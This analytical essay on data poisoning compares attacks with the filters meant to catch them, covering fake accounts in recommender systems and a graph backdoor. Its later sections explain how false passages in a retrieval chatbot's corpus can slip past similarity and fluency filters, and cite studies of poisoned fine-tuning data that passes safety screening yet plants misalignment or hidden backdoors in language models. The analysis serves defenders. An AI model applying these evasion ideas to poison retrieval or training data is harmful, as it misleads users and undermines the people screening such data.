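Cutting the share of fake accounts with both items from 100% to 30% reduced the promotion by about 45% and brought detection close to the level of the earlier attack. Nothing else changes, so this is a fairly clean measure of how much promotion the attacker loses by hiding. The trend isn't smooth, however, since the 50% version was as detectable as the full attack. With only ten fake accounts, a few unusual ones can shift the AUROC noticeably.

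With five fake accounts, the trade-off disappeared. The full version reached 0.19% of users with an AUROC of 0.67, while the 70% version reached 0.27% with an AUROC of 0.56. The 50% and 30% versions had identical AUROCs, probably because both rounded to two accounts with the pair.

Even in the easiest case, the detector's results would be hard to act on. An AUROC of 0.72 might correspond to catching half the fake accounts while wrongly flagging 20% of genuine ones, or about 4,400 false alarms for five fakes. The detector may be weak partly because it averages over every pair of items in an account. An account with eight items, roughly the average in this dataset, contains 28 pairs, only one of which matters.

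### Accounts that are too ordinary

Mao and colleagues also tried an established detector of fake profiles, which spreads suspicion through the network of users and items. Its AUROC never exceeded 0.22, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so it consistently rated fake accounts as less suspicious than genuine ones. They take this as a failure to detect the attack, but a defender who reversed the ranking would have had an AUROC of at least 0.78.

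Another attack shows a similar pattern. DLDA, which Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, generates fake profiles with a model that learns from real ones. On MovieLens-100K, a set of film ratings, they measured how far each user lies from the average user, allowing for normal variation:

| Users | Average distance | Variance of the distance |
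|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1.63 | 0.345 |
| Fake users, AUSH (an older attack) | 1.03 | 0.005 |
| Fake users, DLDA | 1.13 | 0.029 |

Qiao and colleagues treat a shorter distance as better stealth. By that standard the fake users are stealthier than the real ones, which suggests that the standard is wrong. Each fake account would pass a test for outliers, but real users vary more than the fake ones do. A defender could use that difference only after finding a suspicious group to examine, such as accounts opened in the same week. The evidence is limited, because there are only nine fake accounts (1% of the 942 users) and Qiao and colleagues report scores without detection rates.

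Their attack includes a term that pushes the fake profiles apart, and varying it gives another matched comparison. On the two MovieLens datasets, removing the term slightly reduced promotion, so variety did not weaken the attack. On Douban, where the average item has far fewer ratings, the targeted items appeared in 0.36% of users' top-50 lists without the term and at most about 0.31% with it. Similar fake profiles evidently reinforce one another when genuine data are scarce.

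Li, Jin and colleagues, in *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, describe a true backdoor that uses a single fake user. The attack put target items in the top ten for at least 99% of targeted users on four datasets. They call it stealthy because recommendation accuracy barely drops until the trigger appears, but they ran no detector on the fake user. That user is linked to all 20 target items, which a check for unusual combinations might flag.

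### Text that must resemble the question

The film reviews and emails in the filtering experiments are text, but the models received only word counts, so a poisoned "email" could pass every filter and still be gibberish to a reader. Systems that process whole passages allow other checks.

Many chatbots answer a question by retrieving the most similar passages from a collection and passing them to a language model. An attacker who can add to the collection, for instance by editing a public wiki, needs a false passage that the system will retrieve and the model will base its answer on. If the system retrieves five passages and the fifth-best genuine one has a cosine similarity of 0.72 to the question, the false passage must score above 0.72. A filter that removes passages unlike the question then has no effect on a successful attack, because any retrieved passage has already passed a stricter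 test.

A defender could also remove passages with a suspiciously high similarity to the question, say above 0.90. This would catch an attacker who simply repeats the question, but attackers could still use passages that score between 0.72 and 0.90.

Similarity becomes a real constraint when one passage has to answer many unrelated questions. If the vectors for two questions are at right angles, no passage can have a similarity above 0.71 to both, which is just too low here. With four such questions, the maximum is 0.5. If the system ranks passages by a measure that depends on vector length as well as direction, the attacker can compensate with an unusually long vector, but a check on vector length could then find the passage.

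Fluency filters measure something else. They usually calculate perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the wording hard to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{earlier words})\Big)$$

This can expose strings of words that an optimiser assembled to maximise similarity. A false passage in ordinary prose can escape detection, and a plausible sentence is also more likely to influence the model's output, so an attacker who writes this way does not have to give up success for stealth.

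Filters for language model training data have a related weakness. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that poisoned data with little effect alone can create a hidden backdoor when clean, contrasting data is added. A filter that judges each document separately could miss this combined effect.

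### When the filter measures what the attack needs

A filter imposes a cost when the attacker can't reduce the filter's score without also weakening the attack. For most filters, this is true only in certain conditions:

| What the filter measures | What the attack needs | When the two coincide |
|---|---|---|
| A label's distance from the prediction | Enough combined pull on the model | The attacker controls few rows, so each must be far off |
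| Distance along the line between class averages | Items that shift the boundary between classes | The classes are far apart and the averages are trustworthy |
| Distance to the nearest neighbours | No isolation at all | The attacker can't place several poisoned items together |
| How often an account's items appear together | A strong link between two items | Most fake accounts must repeat the same pair |
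| A passage's similarity to the question | High similarity to the question | One passage must serve many unrelated questions |
| Fluency | Retrieval and a believable claim | The attacker relies on artificial strings of words |

Poisoned table rows are easier to detect when there are fewer of them, because each row needs a larger error to do the same damage. With fake customer accounts, the attacker can't make up for smaller numbers by making each purchase more extreme, because an account either bought a book or didn't. When Mao and colleagues halved the number of fake accounts, every version of the attack reached fewer users and became harder to detect.
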